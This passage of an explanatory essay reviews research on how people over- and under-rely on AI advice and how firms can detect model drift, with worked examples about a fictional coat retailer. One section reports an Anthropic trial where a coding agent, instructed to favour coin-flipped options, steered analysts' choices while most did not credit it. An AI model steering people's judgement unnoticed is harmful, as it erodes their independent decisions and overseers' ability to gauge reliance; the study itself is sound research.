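Researchers can avoid these gaps by setting tasks whose answers they already know. The method goes back to the students' flight simulation, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* The students with the aid caught about 35% of the wrong directives the researchers had planted. Their overall scores imply that they failed to act on roughly 5% of the correct prompts, though many of those failures were probably slips made while they were busy with a joystick. These figures happen to be close to those for the invented retailer.

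*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) tested professional judgement by having 180 radiologists assess chest X-rays drawn from 324 past cases. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw a model's predicted probabilities of disease and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, then compared their assessments with those of a panel of specialists. Seeing the patient's history improved the radiologists' accuracy on average, but seeing the model's predictions did not, even though the model alone was more accurate than almost two-thirds of them.

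The average includes both gains and losses, because the predictions tended to help when the model was confident and to do harm when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the disappointing result to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the model too little weight compared with their own reading, which is under-reliance. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although both were based on the same X-ray. The buyer makes the same mistake when taking comfort from a model that uses the same sales figures. The paper concludes that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either the radiologist or the model than to both.

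Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found a similar result across many tasks in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. Each experiment had measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The combination usually beat people alone, but on average it did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

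Whether combining people with AI improved results depended on which was more accurate alone. When the AI was more accurate, adding people made results worse than the AI's by 0.54 standard deviations. When the people were more accurate, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. The first result looks mainly like under-reliance, because people who accepted every recommendation would have matched the AI. The second shows that people who know a task well can accept good advice from a weaker system and reject much of the bad.

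The second result may not hold when a shift makes a model worse than the staff who use it. People who have always been better at a task than their software are in a different position from a buyer whose software was better than her for five years and stopped being so in October. The meta-analysis also doesn't measure how often people accepted wrong advice, because it compares final scores. A team can score below the AI alone by rejecting good advice, or below the people alone by accepting bad advice, and many teams presumably do some of each.

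### Advice from a chatbot

Most of those experiments predate the widespread use of chatbots. Later studies have tested whether people also defer to large language models, which can generate arguments for their answers. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 participants at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. Participants answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Some could consult an AI assistant, and the researchers controlled whether its answers were correct.

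The paper calls the result "cognitive surrender", meaning that people accept an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Participants followed 92.7% of the correct recommendations and nearly 80% of the wrong ones, according to Newstream's *Slepá víra v AI může být nový ekonomický problém*, a Czech business article on the findings. That is a catch rate of about 20% and a false-override rate of about 7%. In signal detection terms, d′ is about 0.6, roughly half that of the invented buyers, so the participants could tell good advice from bad, but not well.

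However, 80% overstates how much the AI changed people's answers, because many would have been wrong without it. PsyPost reports that participants got about 46% of questions right alone, 71% with correct advice and 31% with faulty advice. Faulty advice therefore reduced the number of right answers by about a third (15 points out of 46), and correct advice reduced the number of wrong ones by nearly half (25 out of 54). With an assistant that was right half the time, participants would have averaged 51%, slightly better than alone. They would have done worse than alone if its accuracy fell below about 38%.

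People in the three experiments accepted faulty AI answers 73.2% of the time and overruled them 19.7% of the time, according to figures from the paper reported in Orland's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking*. In the remaining 7% or so of cases, people presumably rejected the AI's answer but gave a different wrong one. A firm that counts every departure from a bad recommendation as a success would count these wrong answers as successes too.

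One of Shaw and Nave's experiments put participants under time pressure, and another paid them for correct answers and gave them feedback. Both conditions changed how well people did, but faulty advice still reduced accuracy. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong advice, and people who enjoyed hard thinking were less likely to. However, the puzzles had no professional consequences, and a participant who had never seen the assistant fail had little reason to expect it to.

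Letting people decline to answer doesn't seem to prevent over-reliance. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say they didn't know. Far fewer said so when they were shown an AI suggestion, which was always wrong. Accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while confidence almost doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones helped only slightly. But because every suggestion was wrong, participants who judged the advice well would look the same as those who reject all advice.

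### A label on the same document

Managers may check work less closely if they believe an AI "employee" produced it. Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) tested this with about 1,200 managers in personnel and finance. According to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, each manager had 20 minutes to review five documents containing planted errors. The researchers told some managers that an AI tool had written the documents, others that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had, and the rest that a person called Alex had. The documents were identical, so any difference between the groups came from the label.

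BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers found 18% fewer errors when the firm framed the AI as an employee, and that the share of accountability they gave to individuals fell by nine percentage points. In a more detailed analysis, the researchers compared framing the AI as an employee with framing it as a tool. The employee framing had a clear effect on managers whose organisations already list AI agents on their organisation charts, who caught 16% fewer errors and asked for another review 44% more often. It had little effect on other managers.

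About 23% of the 1,261 managers surveyed worked for organisations that had AI agents on the organisation chart, according to MIT IDE, a digital-economy research centre. That is around 290 people, or fewer than 100 for each label, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Managers at such firms may also differ in other ways. News coverage has also blurred the comparison. *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (The Star, 2026) contrasts the AI employee with a human author, which is a different comparison.

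The study shows how the catch rate changes, but not how often managers changed something that was already right. Managers who read more carefully may also make that mistake more often. The extra requests for review suggest that some managers expected somebody else to check.

### Analysts and a coin flip

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial published by the AI company Anthropic in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied a situation in which no answer is wrong. They asked 50 professional analysts to estimate whether an advisory programme had helped the farms of a fictional cooperative, and to recommend expanding or ending the programme. The analysts worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

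*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices that the analysts had to make, all of which competent people could make differently. For example, they could measure the harvest per hectare or per dollar of operating cost, and cover every farm in the cooperative or only those that had enrolled. For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, but the analysts didn't know this. The agent had instructions to argue honestly and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

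The analysts took the agent's side 86% of the time, when chance alone would have produced 50%. Suppose that on a share *d* of decisions they simply adopted the agent's choice, and that on the rest they chose as they would have without it, agreeing with the coin half the time. Then

d + (1 − d)/2 = 0.86

and *d* is 72%. This matches the paper's own estimate that an option became 72 percentage points more popular when the agent favoured it.

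KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, so many analysts probably had no view to change. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that among analysts who had already picked a side, 60% switched when the agent disagreed, compared with 6% when it agreed. This is stronger evidence of influence, but it comes from few decisions, because analysts took a position first in at most about 46 of the 200 and the agent will have disagreed in only some of those.

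The agent's influence on the final recommendation was less certain. When its advice favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, against 36% when it favoured ending the programme, but this difference was not statistically significant in the main analysis. In an analysis that Herdağdelen and colleagues label exploratory, the coin flips for the four earlier choices alone correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the most common one. If this result holds up, the agent's advice on earlier choices could determine a manager's final recommendation even when the manager rejects its advice on the last question.

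More than half the analysts regarded the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. An organisation that measured reliance by asking its staff would probably have underestimated it.

This trial comes closer to measuring the agent's real authority than over-reliance in the strict sense. The agent largely settled choices that the analysts signed, but both options were defensible, so nobody accepted a wrong recommendation and a catch rate would be meaningless. Such choices matter when conditions may have changed. Whether to forecast coat sales from the last five years of data or only the last year is the same kind of judgement call, and before the winter both may look reasonable. If every analyst in the firm takes the same advice, nobody will have tried the alternative.

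The trial exaggerated the agent's bias, because Anthropic told it to argue for a side. But even without that instruction, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of test runs, as KIberblick notes, so analysts who use it might converge on its usual choices. The trial also used only one dataset, which was artificial, and the analysts knew the methods but not the field. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had begun.

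Anthropic was also studying its own product. It chose the task and wrote the agent's instructions, and outsiders have not yet shown the same result with another company's agent. The finding is unfavourable to the product, which makes deliberate bias less likely, although a software company could benefit from a reputation for making persuasive products.

The trial also doesn't show that the analysts would have done better without the agent. Eleven others chose to work without one, and Mediafax reports that six of them made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used it. The eleven also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes compared with 65. They were less experienced on average, so the agent may not explain the whole difference. But a firm that banned agents because analysts defer to them could easily end up with worse analysis.

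### Participants who stopped using an algorithm

People sometimes abandon an algorithm after trying it, which looks like the opposite of over-reliance. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) ran a pricing game with 300 participants in Germany. Each participant played a firm with one competitor, and the firm with the lower price sold to all 60 customers. One group set its own prices. Participants in a second group could let an algorithm set their prices for a whole round of the game, which lasted many periods. Participants in a third group could use the algorithm's prices as recommendations and override them.

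Between 45% and 86% of participants adopted the algorithm, depending on the round and the group. Adoption was higher when participants could override the algorithm, but it declined over the five rounds in both groups. Because the researchers had told participants that the algorithm could raise their profits, the decline might seem at first glance to show people giving up on good software.

The payoffs suggest a better reason. The algorithm starts by charging 4, the highest price customers will pay. If both firms do so, they split the customers and earn 120 each per period. A competitor who charges 3 instead takes every customer and earns 180, while the algorithm's user earns nothing. The algorithm then charges 1 as a penalty. If the competitor matches that price, each firm earns 30, and the algorithm goes back to charging 4. A competitor who keeps doing this averages 105 per period, a little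 less than the 120 he would earn by cooperating, but the algorithm's user averages only 15. If both firms had charged 2, each would have earned 60.

Normann and colleagues found that this kind of undercutting, together with repeated overrides, drove prices down and discouraged people from using the algorithm. By the last round, prices were highest in the group that had no algorithm. Participants who stopped using it may therefore have learned correctly that it did badly against human opponents. It had learned its strategy by playing other algorithms, so playing against people was in effect a distribution shift. The experiment shows that people can use an algorithm less as they gain experience with it, but it is poor evidence that they were wrong to do so.

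Better evidence of under-reliance comes from the studies of radiologists, and of the hiring managers and bail judges whose overrides tended to make results worse. These professionals were doing their usual kind of work, and the advice was on average better than their own judgement. Shaw and Nave's participants, by contrast, received faulty advice far more often than a user of a good forecasting model would. An experiment with many planted errors will show a lot of over-reliance, whereas with a highly accurate model almost the only mistake people can make is to reject its advice.

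### Whether the kind of model matters

The evidence on radiologists, hiring and bail comes from studies of predictive models, as does most of the evidence in the meta-analysis. Skitka's simpler aid gave prompts that the researchers had scripted, and Normann's algorithm chose prices without forecasting anything. The Wharton and Anthropic experiments used language models. The managers in the BCG study read labelled documents, so their results depend on what they believed about the author rather than on how any system worked.

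The audit table works for all of these wherever there is a right answer, but the size of the effects probably differs between predictive models and language models. A predictive model gives the buyer a number without an argument for it, whereas a language model also supplies the argument, which Anthropic's analysts went on to use as their own. The buyer can also compare hundreds of the same model's forecasts for the same kind of product with sales, while someone who asks a chatbot a new question each day has much less of a record to learn from. Both differences suggest that people will defer more to language models than to forecasts of equal accuracy, although none of these studies compared the two directly.

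A retailer estimating how its buyers treat a bare forecast should therefore give more weight to the radiologists' results than to the 80% from the Wharton puzzles. If its forecasting software also writes a paragraph on why long coats will sell, the Anthropic trial becomes more relevant. A simple test would be to show the paragraph on a random half of the orders and compare the catch rates and false-override rates of the two halves. If the paragraph makes buyers more likely to accept both right and wrong orders, it is increasing their deference to the model without helping them judge its recommendations.

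## Testing whether staff notice when a model no longer fits

Planted errors can show how often people accept wrong advice. A buyer whose model stops working in October must also notice that she can no longer rely on advice she was right to accept last year. If she does notice, the share of wrong recommendations she catches should rise as the model's accuracy falls.

### Younger defendants and shorter biographies

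In *You'd Better Stop!*, Chiang and Yin (2021) studied people's reliance on machine-learning models under covariate shift, where the mix of cases changes. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) compared familiar and unfamiliar cases in three tasks. One model predicted whether a defendant released before trial would be rearrested or miss court, another whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and a third a person's profession from a short online biography. The researchers trained the first two models only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, and the third only on biographies of at least 281 characters.

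For each task, 1,296 crowdworkers each judged ten cases of the kind the model had learned from and ten of a kind it hadn't (younger defendants or shorter biographies). One group worked without help from the model, so that group's accuracy can be compared with the model's.

| Task | Cases | People alone | Model alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release before trial | Familiar | 60.9% | 68.4% | −7.5 |
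| | Unfamiliar | 55.9% | 55.0% | +0.9 |
| Reoffending | Familiar | 60.0% | 65.5% | −5.5 |
| | Unfamiliar | 54.5% | 56.1% | −1.6 |
| Profession | Familiar | 63.5% | 84.1% | −20.6 |
| | Unfamiliar | 68.4% | 76.6% | −8.2 |

In the release task, people went from well behind the model to slightly ahead of it because the model's accuracy fell by more than 13 points on young defendants, while theirs fell by 5. People did better on the unfamiliar cases only in the profession task, where the model's decline still accounted for 7.5 of the 12.4 points by which the gap narrowed.

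The same thing can happen when people and a model work together. In a yes-or-no task, overriding a wrong prediction always gives the right answer, so the team's accuracy exceeds the model's by

(1 − a)·c − a·f

where *a* is the model's accuracy, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-override rate. Suppose people override 40% of wrong predictions and 30% of right ones, whatever the defendant's age. With a model that is right 68% of the time, they do 7.6 points worse than the model alone. If its accuracy drops to 55%, they do 1.5 points better. These invented rates come close to the real figures for the release task, although the people in the example behave identically in both conditions. A manager whose staff start to outperform the model should therefore not assume that they have noticed anything.

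With the model's help, Liu and colleagues' participants came closer to its accuracy on unfamiliar cases, but they never significantly exceeded it. The researchers recognised that the gap could have narrowed only because the model was less accurate on those cases, so they also measured how often people agreed with its predictions. In the two tasks about defendants, agreement was around ten points lower for younger defendants. In the release task, people agreed less often with the model's wrong predictions about this group, as one would expect if they had noticed a problem.

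However, agreement in the release task also fell among participants who never saw the predictions. They can't have been reacting to the model, so at least part of the fall must be because people and the model judge young defendants differently. In the reoffending task, agreement did not fall significantly in two of the three groups who saw predictions. In the profession task, people agreed with the model slightly more often on the unfamiliar cases. Liu and colleagues suggest that a short biography left people less sure of their own answer. The extra agreement did little harm, since people mainly became more likely to accept correct predictions.

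Some participants could change a defendant's details and see how the prediction changed. They were no less likely to accept wrong predictions than people given a fixed explanation, but in the tasks about defendants more of them said the assistance was useful.

The model's accuracy probably fell more in the experiment than it typically would, because the researchers chose age and length cutoffs that would widen the gap in accuracy. The participants were crowdworkers who had at most six training examples. Since each person saw both kinds of case, the experiment could not show how people respond when a model they have used successfully gets worse.

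### Advice that gets worse partway through

In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), Shaoshan Liu reanalysed a chess experiment with thirty trials. In each trial, participants chose a move, saw an AI's advice and then made a final choice. For one group, the advice went from 80% right to 20% right after the twentieth trial.

This group's final choice was a good move 69.6% of the time in the ten trials before the change, but only 20.8% of the time in the next five, about what they would have scored by accepting every recommendation. The moves they chose before seeing the advice showed no comparable decline, so the advice caused the drop. Over the last five trials they recovered to 32.8%, but only 4 of the 48 participants in the individual analysis got back to 90% of their earlier score. They might have recovered further with more time. Still, few market changes are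 as drastic as this fall in the advice's accuracy from 80% to 20%, and five bad trials were not enough for most people to adapt.

*CRiDiT* (2026), which tracks people's trust in an AI system while they use it, supports the same conclusion. The system got worse on 25 occasions, and on 16 of them measured trust did not change at all. Experts responded no faster than non-experts. But 25 events is a small sample, and Skitka's work with students had already shown that people's opinion of a system can be a poor guide to how they use it. The chess results are stronger evidence because they record what people did.

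### Call screeners with the wrong scores

A fault in a child-welfare system tested experienced staff on real decisions. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers answer a hotline and decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a model that scored each report from 1 to 20, based on the chance that a child would later be removed from home or reported again. If the score for removal was 18 or more, the software marked the case as a mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop it.

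For some time, a fault in the database queries fed zeros into the model in place of part of a family's real history. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later recalculated the scores for *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) and compared them with those the workers had seen.

The workers had been taking the model into account. They investigated 58% of the highest-risk cases before it was introduced and 71% afterwards. But they overrode 34% of all the flags that marked a case for mandatory investigation, and 43% of the mistaken ones, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval. They must therefore have overridden fewer than 34% of the correct flags, so they could tell correct flags from mistaken ones, though not sharply.

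Workers did much better when a score was too low. Among cases shown with a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others. These seem to have been good choices, because social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of those scored too low and for 15% of the rest. When a case deserved the mandatory mark, workers were about equally likely to investigate it whatever score they saw, even if that score was more than 12 points too low. Outside the highest band, they showed little sign of recognising scores that were too high. An alarming phone call is a stronger reason to disregard a low score than a quiet call is to disregard a high one.

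A score counts as "wrong" here if it differed from the recalculated one, and a worker could also have good reasons to depart from a correct score. The comparison is retrospective, so the workers' success could have several causes. De-Arteaga and colleagues emphasise that the workers heard the call and could look up the family's records, which had the correct history even when the model had received a zero. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the model existed.

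The workers do not seem to have discovered the fault, however. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that they might have detected it if the software had displayed the model's inputs, though they might instead have trusted the display and stopped opening the records. Staff can evidently correct many individual errors without realising that the errors have a common cause. Their corrections protect the families whose cases they catch, but the model keeps producing wrong scores for everyone else.

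### Why the call workers did better

The call workers had evidence that the model lacked, while the crowdworkers judging defendants had the same seven facts as the model. That is probably the most important difference between the two settings, but having a view of their own isn't always enough to make people reject bad advice. The chess players had picked a move before the advice appeared, and many abandoned it for a worse one.

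The fault in Allegheny County was also an easier problem than a change in taste. It corrupted the model's inputs, but a family's true history still predicted risk as well as before. After a concept shift, that kind of relationship changes, and staff experience can go out of date along with the model. A buyer who checks the forecast against her own accurate records will find that long coats sold well last winter. To tell whether taste has changed, she needs evidence from this season, such as shop assistants' reports.

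Without information about a model's performance, people may judge it by whether it agrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that in this situation people's reliance on a model depended on how often it matched the answers they felt confident about. This is sensible if those answers are usually right, but they may not be after conditions change.

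Experience may make people harder to mislead. Shaoshan Liu also reanalysed two studies in which people answered 24 questions and received wrong advice on five of them. On those five, 244 non-experts judging art were right 51% of the time before the advice and 34% after it. In the other study, accuracy fell from 51% to 44% among 223 participants with an average of more than 15 years' experience in dermatology. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed. The dermatology group also rejected more good advice, so some of their resistance to bad advice was resistance to advice in general. When they were wrong and the advice was right, they corrected themselves about 10% of the time, compared with 31% for the art group.

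Software can sometimes help staff notice that a model doesn't fit a case by pointing out that the case is unlike the training data. In an online experiment reported in *Warnings and Endorsements*, DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues asked people to adjust an AI's predictions for familiar and unfamiliar cases. People who saw both kinds ended up 143% to 176% further from the best prediction than people who saw only one, because they made similar adjustments to both when the unfamiliar cases needed larger ones. A warning on unfamiliar cases reduced the average distance by 35%, an endorsement on familiar cases reduced it by 28%, and using both reduced it by 49%.

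These labels depend on the recorded facts, so a coat with the same cut and price as last year's would get an endorsement even if customers had stopped buying it. Warnings can also increase trust in predictions that don't carry one. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports that when people saw descriptions of an AI's weak spots, they relied on it more in cases without a description. How much the descriptions helped depended on whether people could already see the failures and whether they knew the right answer once they knew the AI was wrong.

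### A drill with planted cases

An organisation can test its own staff by simulating a shift. For example, a retailer could take a past season in which tastes changed, retrain a copy of its model only on data from before the change, and show buyers the copy's forecasts for that season's orders. The copy would make the kind of mistakes the real model would have made, and the retailer could check whether buyers noticed them because it would already know how each product sold. Buyers may remember the season, so it would help to use another region's products and remove the dates.

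Each planted case should include the evidence a buyer would have had at the time, such as shop reports and early sales, in the order it originally arrived. Without that evidence, the drill would only test whether buyers can guess. The retailer should put the cases in the normal queue, stop them before they reach a supplier, and tell buyers that drills take place but not when. A lender or hospital should use closed cases so that no real applicant or patient is affected.

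Shaoshan Liu's proposed stress test adds some useful precautions. The organisation should measure performance before the change, decide in advance what the change will be, run the test long enough to see whether people recover, and record what happens when the advice is right. It is also worth recording buyers' own figures before they see the forecast. In a trip-planning study that Liu reanalysed, how well people did with bad advice appeared to depend on the task's complexity, but most of that difference was already present in their first answers.

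Suppose the retailer's buyers start with a catch rate of 30% and a false-override rate of 5%, and 40% of the planted forecasts are wrong after the simulated shift. They might respond in any of these ways.

| Buyers' response to the shift | Catch rate | False-override rate | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| They carry on as before | 30% | 5% | 31% |
| They become more sceptical of every forecast | 61% | 20% | 28% |
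| They work out which products have changed | 60% | 6% | 20% |

Buyers in the first row have noticed nothing, although their override rate has doubled. Buyers in the second row know that something is wrong but not where. A drill that measured only the catch rate would rank the second row above the third, where buyers make far fewer errors.

If ten buyers each had twenty planted cases, about 80 forecasts would be wrong. That is enough to tell the first row from the third, but not enough to assess individual buyers.

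The drill should also measure how long it takes before somebody reports a problem with the model to a person who can act on it. If each wrong forecast leads to a report with probability *r*, the chance of at least one report after *n* wrong forecasts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Buyers who override 30% of wrong forecasts but report only one override in fifteen have an *r* of 2%. It would take about 35 wrong forecasts to give an even chance of a report, but only seven if buyers reported one override in three. The retailer might get an earlier alarm by making problems easier to report than by trying to make buyers more sceptical. The formula treats reports as independent, which is optimistic if each buyer assumes that a colleague has already reported the problem.

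Some drills will end without an alarm. The retailer should record these as "no alarm after 80 wrong forecasts", because averaging only the drills in which staff raised an alarm would make them look faster than they are. It should also run the same exercise with a model that still works. If a team raises the alarm just as quickly with the working model, it has not detected the shift in the other drills.

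Good results would not prove that staff will notice a real change. Buyers who know about the drills may check more carefully for a while, and the retailer can only simulate changes that it has seen or imagined. A drill also compresses a season's evidence into a few days, whereas real sales figures arrive over months, alongside the effects of other changes. Drills also reveal little about what happens after staff raise the alarm. Zillow's pricing staff might well have passed such a drill, because they had noticed that the company was paying too much.

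Poor results are easier to interpret, provided that the planted cases were realistic and the evidence was sufficient. If buyers expect a drill, have the shop reports and still approve most of the wrong orders, they are unlikely to do better in a busy week without warning.

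## Detecting that conditions have moved

A retailer's software can help its buyers notice that tastes have changed by comparing this season's data with earlier data and raising an alarm when they differ too much. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of such methods, separates those that track a model's errors from those that compare distributions of data. Tracking errors measures what the retailer cares about, but the retailer has to wait for the outcomes. Comparing distributions avoids that wait, though it may find differences that don't affect the model's accuracy. A sensible routine uses both and starts with whatever data arrive first.

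To detect a change in conditions, analysts usually compare new data with the data they used to train the model, because the model's predictions depend on what was true then. The data they compare against should also cover the same part of the year, so that they don't mistake a normal seasonal change, such as the rise in coat sales every October, for a change in conditions.

### The population stability index

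Lenders, whose supervisors expect them to monitor their models, commonly check the inputs with a figure called the population stability index. An analyst sorts applicants into bins, for example by income, and works out each bin's share of applicants in the reference period and now. The index is

PSI = Σ (current share − reference share) × ln(current share / reference share)

where the sum runs over the bins. Suppose the analyst chose four income bands that each held 25% of applicants when the lender built its model.

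| Income band | Reference share | Current share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25% | 10% | 0.137 |
| Second | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| Third | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| Highest | 25% | 40% | 0.071 |

The index is 0.23. Increases and decreases in the shares both add to it, so they can't cancel out. It also depends heavily on the reference period. If the shares had moved in equal steps over six months and the lender had compared each month with the one before, the index would never have exceeded 0.01.

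*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes the customary reading of the population stability index, in which a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small one, and 0.25 or more a substantial one. If a lender's lowest-income applicants fell from a quarter of the total to a tenth, the change would count as small. Other firms set their alarm at 0.2, and the same figures would trigger it.

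These thresholds ignore the number of applicants, although small samples vary a good deal by chance. With *k* bins, *n* new applicants and a large reference sample, the index averages roughly (*k* − 1)/*n* when nothing has changed. For ten bins and 50 applicants that is 0.18, which is close to the level that triggers an alarm. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring with ten bins, a threshold of 0.2 and a dataset with 14 facts about each person. Each day's cases came from the same data as the reference, so every alarm was false. At 50 cases a day, the index set off an alarm on all 30 days. At 150 cases it did so on about 12 days, at 200 on fewer than two, and from 300 upwards on none. The simulation used only one dataset, so 300 cases a day may not be enough elsewhere.

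With large samples, standard significance tests can flag changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose customers were 50% male when it built its model and are 50.5% male now, with 100,000 customers in each sample. One common test flags this as a real change, with a p-value of 0.15%, though hardly anyone would rebuild a model because of it. The stability index for the same change is 0.0001.

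A lender can also miss a real shift by chance. In *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022), a shift designed to score about 0.25 scored below 0.25 in 27.5% of the simulated samples.

Even a precise index measures only how much the inputs have changed, which may have little to do with how well the model works. *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a web shop that predicts which customers will leave. If the shop advertises to young people, its customers' ages change but the model still works. If a competitor launches a product line for young people, the shop's young customers visit fewer pages and start to leave for a reason that isn't in the model's data. Both events change the inputs, and nobody can tell from the inputs alone which one has made the predictions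 worse.

An analyst can also compare the model's predictions, using bins for predicted risk instead of income. This is somewhat more informative because it ignores changes in facts that hardly affect the prediction. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) provided early evidence for the approach, using models that recognise handwritten digits and small photographs. The researchers altered the new images, for example by rotating them or adding noise, and measured how often various tests detected the change. Comparing the models' outputs worked best overall. With 100 images, it detected 47% of the shifts, against 36% for comparing the raw images. With 10,000 images, the figures were 79% and 72%. Small shifts were much harder to detect than large ones. With 100 images, comparing outputs caught 82% of large shifts but only 14% of small ones.

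However, Rabanser and colleagues changed the pictures or their mix without changing what each picture showed (a rotated 6 is still a 6), so there was always a difference in the pictures for their tests to detect.

### Same coats, twice the errors

Customers' tastes can change without affecting the model's inputs. Suppose the retailer split its coat orders equally among four lengths last year and does the same this year.

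| Coat length | Share of orders, both years | Wrong forecasts last year | Wrong forecasts this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waist | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| Hip | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| Knee | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| Ankle | 25% | 10% | 50% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 20% |

Shoppers now like the longest coats less, and the model's errors have doubled. The population stability index is still zero because each length has the same share of orders as before, which makes every term 0 × ln(1). If the other inputs are also unchanged, the forecasts will be too, so comparing them with earlier forecasts won't reveal the problem either.

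A better index would not solve this problem. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that even an analyst who knew everything about the old inputs and outcomes, and everything about the new inputs, could not in general work out how accurate a model now is. The new inputs are compatible with many versions of P(y|x), the probability of an outcome given the inputs, and these imply different accuracies. To work out the accuracy, the analyst has to assume enough about the shift to rule out all but one version.

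The assumption matters even when the inputs have visibly changed. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two overlapping bell curves, but a simpler example is a lender that records only whether each borrower has missed a payment. 20% of its borrowers have, and 60% of them default, compared with 10% of the others. The model predicts default for anyone who has missed a payment, and is wrong about 16% of borrowers. Suppose the share who have missed a payment then rises to 40%.

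If this is a covariate shift, borrowers with and without a missed payment are each as risky as before. The model is wrong about 40% of those with a missed payment and 10% of the rest, so its error rate is 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 10% = 22%. If it is a prior probability shift, defaulters and payers look the same as before but there are more defaulters. In the old data, 60% of defaulters and 10% of payers had a missed payment, so 60% of borrowers must now be defaulters for 40% of all borrowers to have a missed payment. The model's error rate is then 28%, although the lender sees the same records in both cases.

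Every method that estimates accuracy without outcomes makes some assumption of this kind. Garg and colleagues propose one that uses the model's confidence. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases below it equals the model's error rate on those cases. The share of new cases below the same threshold is then the estimated error rate for the new cases. On standard image and text datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. In the coats example, the estimate would stay at 10%.

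In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) instead look for disagreement between predictive models. They report few false alarms when a shift is harmless, and they tested the method on a large set of hospital records. This method, too, requires some change in the inputs.

Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, added artificial shifts to about 590,000 transactions from a fraud-detection dataset and hid the outcomes for 30 to 180 days. A combination of indirect checks detected the covariate shift and a mixed shift every time, but never detected a concept shift that left the inputs unchanged.

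The best evidence on how often concept shift explains a fall in accuracy comes from census and traffic data. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained models in one place and used them in another, such as California and Puerto Rico. Accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points in 169 pairs of source and target data, and the researchers attributed most of the fall to concept shift in at least 80% of these pairs (one passage of the paper gives 80%, another 87%). They suspect missing variables are the cause, since earnings in Puerto Rico depend on local economic conditions that the census data leave out. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, a 2024 revision of the paper, reports that algorithms designed to withstand shifts did no better than ordinary ones.

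Missing variables are a problem for shops too, because nobody records why a customer put a coat back. But nearly all of these comparisons are between places, and a retailer worries more about changes over time. The paper's main comparison over time is of public health insurance coverage in 2010 and 2017, where only 13% of the fall in accuracy came from concept shift. The 80% is therefore a poor guide to how many market changes a stability index would miss.

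### Outcomes that arrive too late

To find a concept shift that leaves the inputs alone, the retailer has to compare forecasts with outcomes. This takes surprisingly few cases. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a rise in the error rate from *p₀* to *p₁*, it needs about

n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

To detect a rise in the error rate from 10% to 20%, the retailer would need to check about 70 orders and raise the alarm if 12 or more were wrong. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% would take nearly 1,500 orders, but a rise that small would do much less damage.

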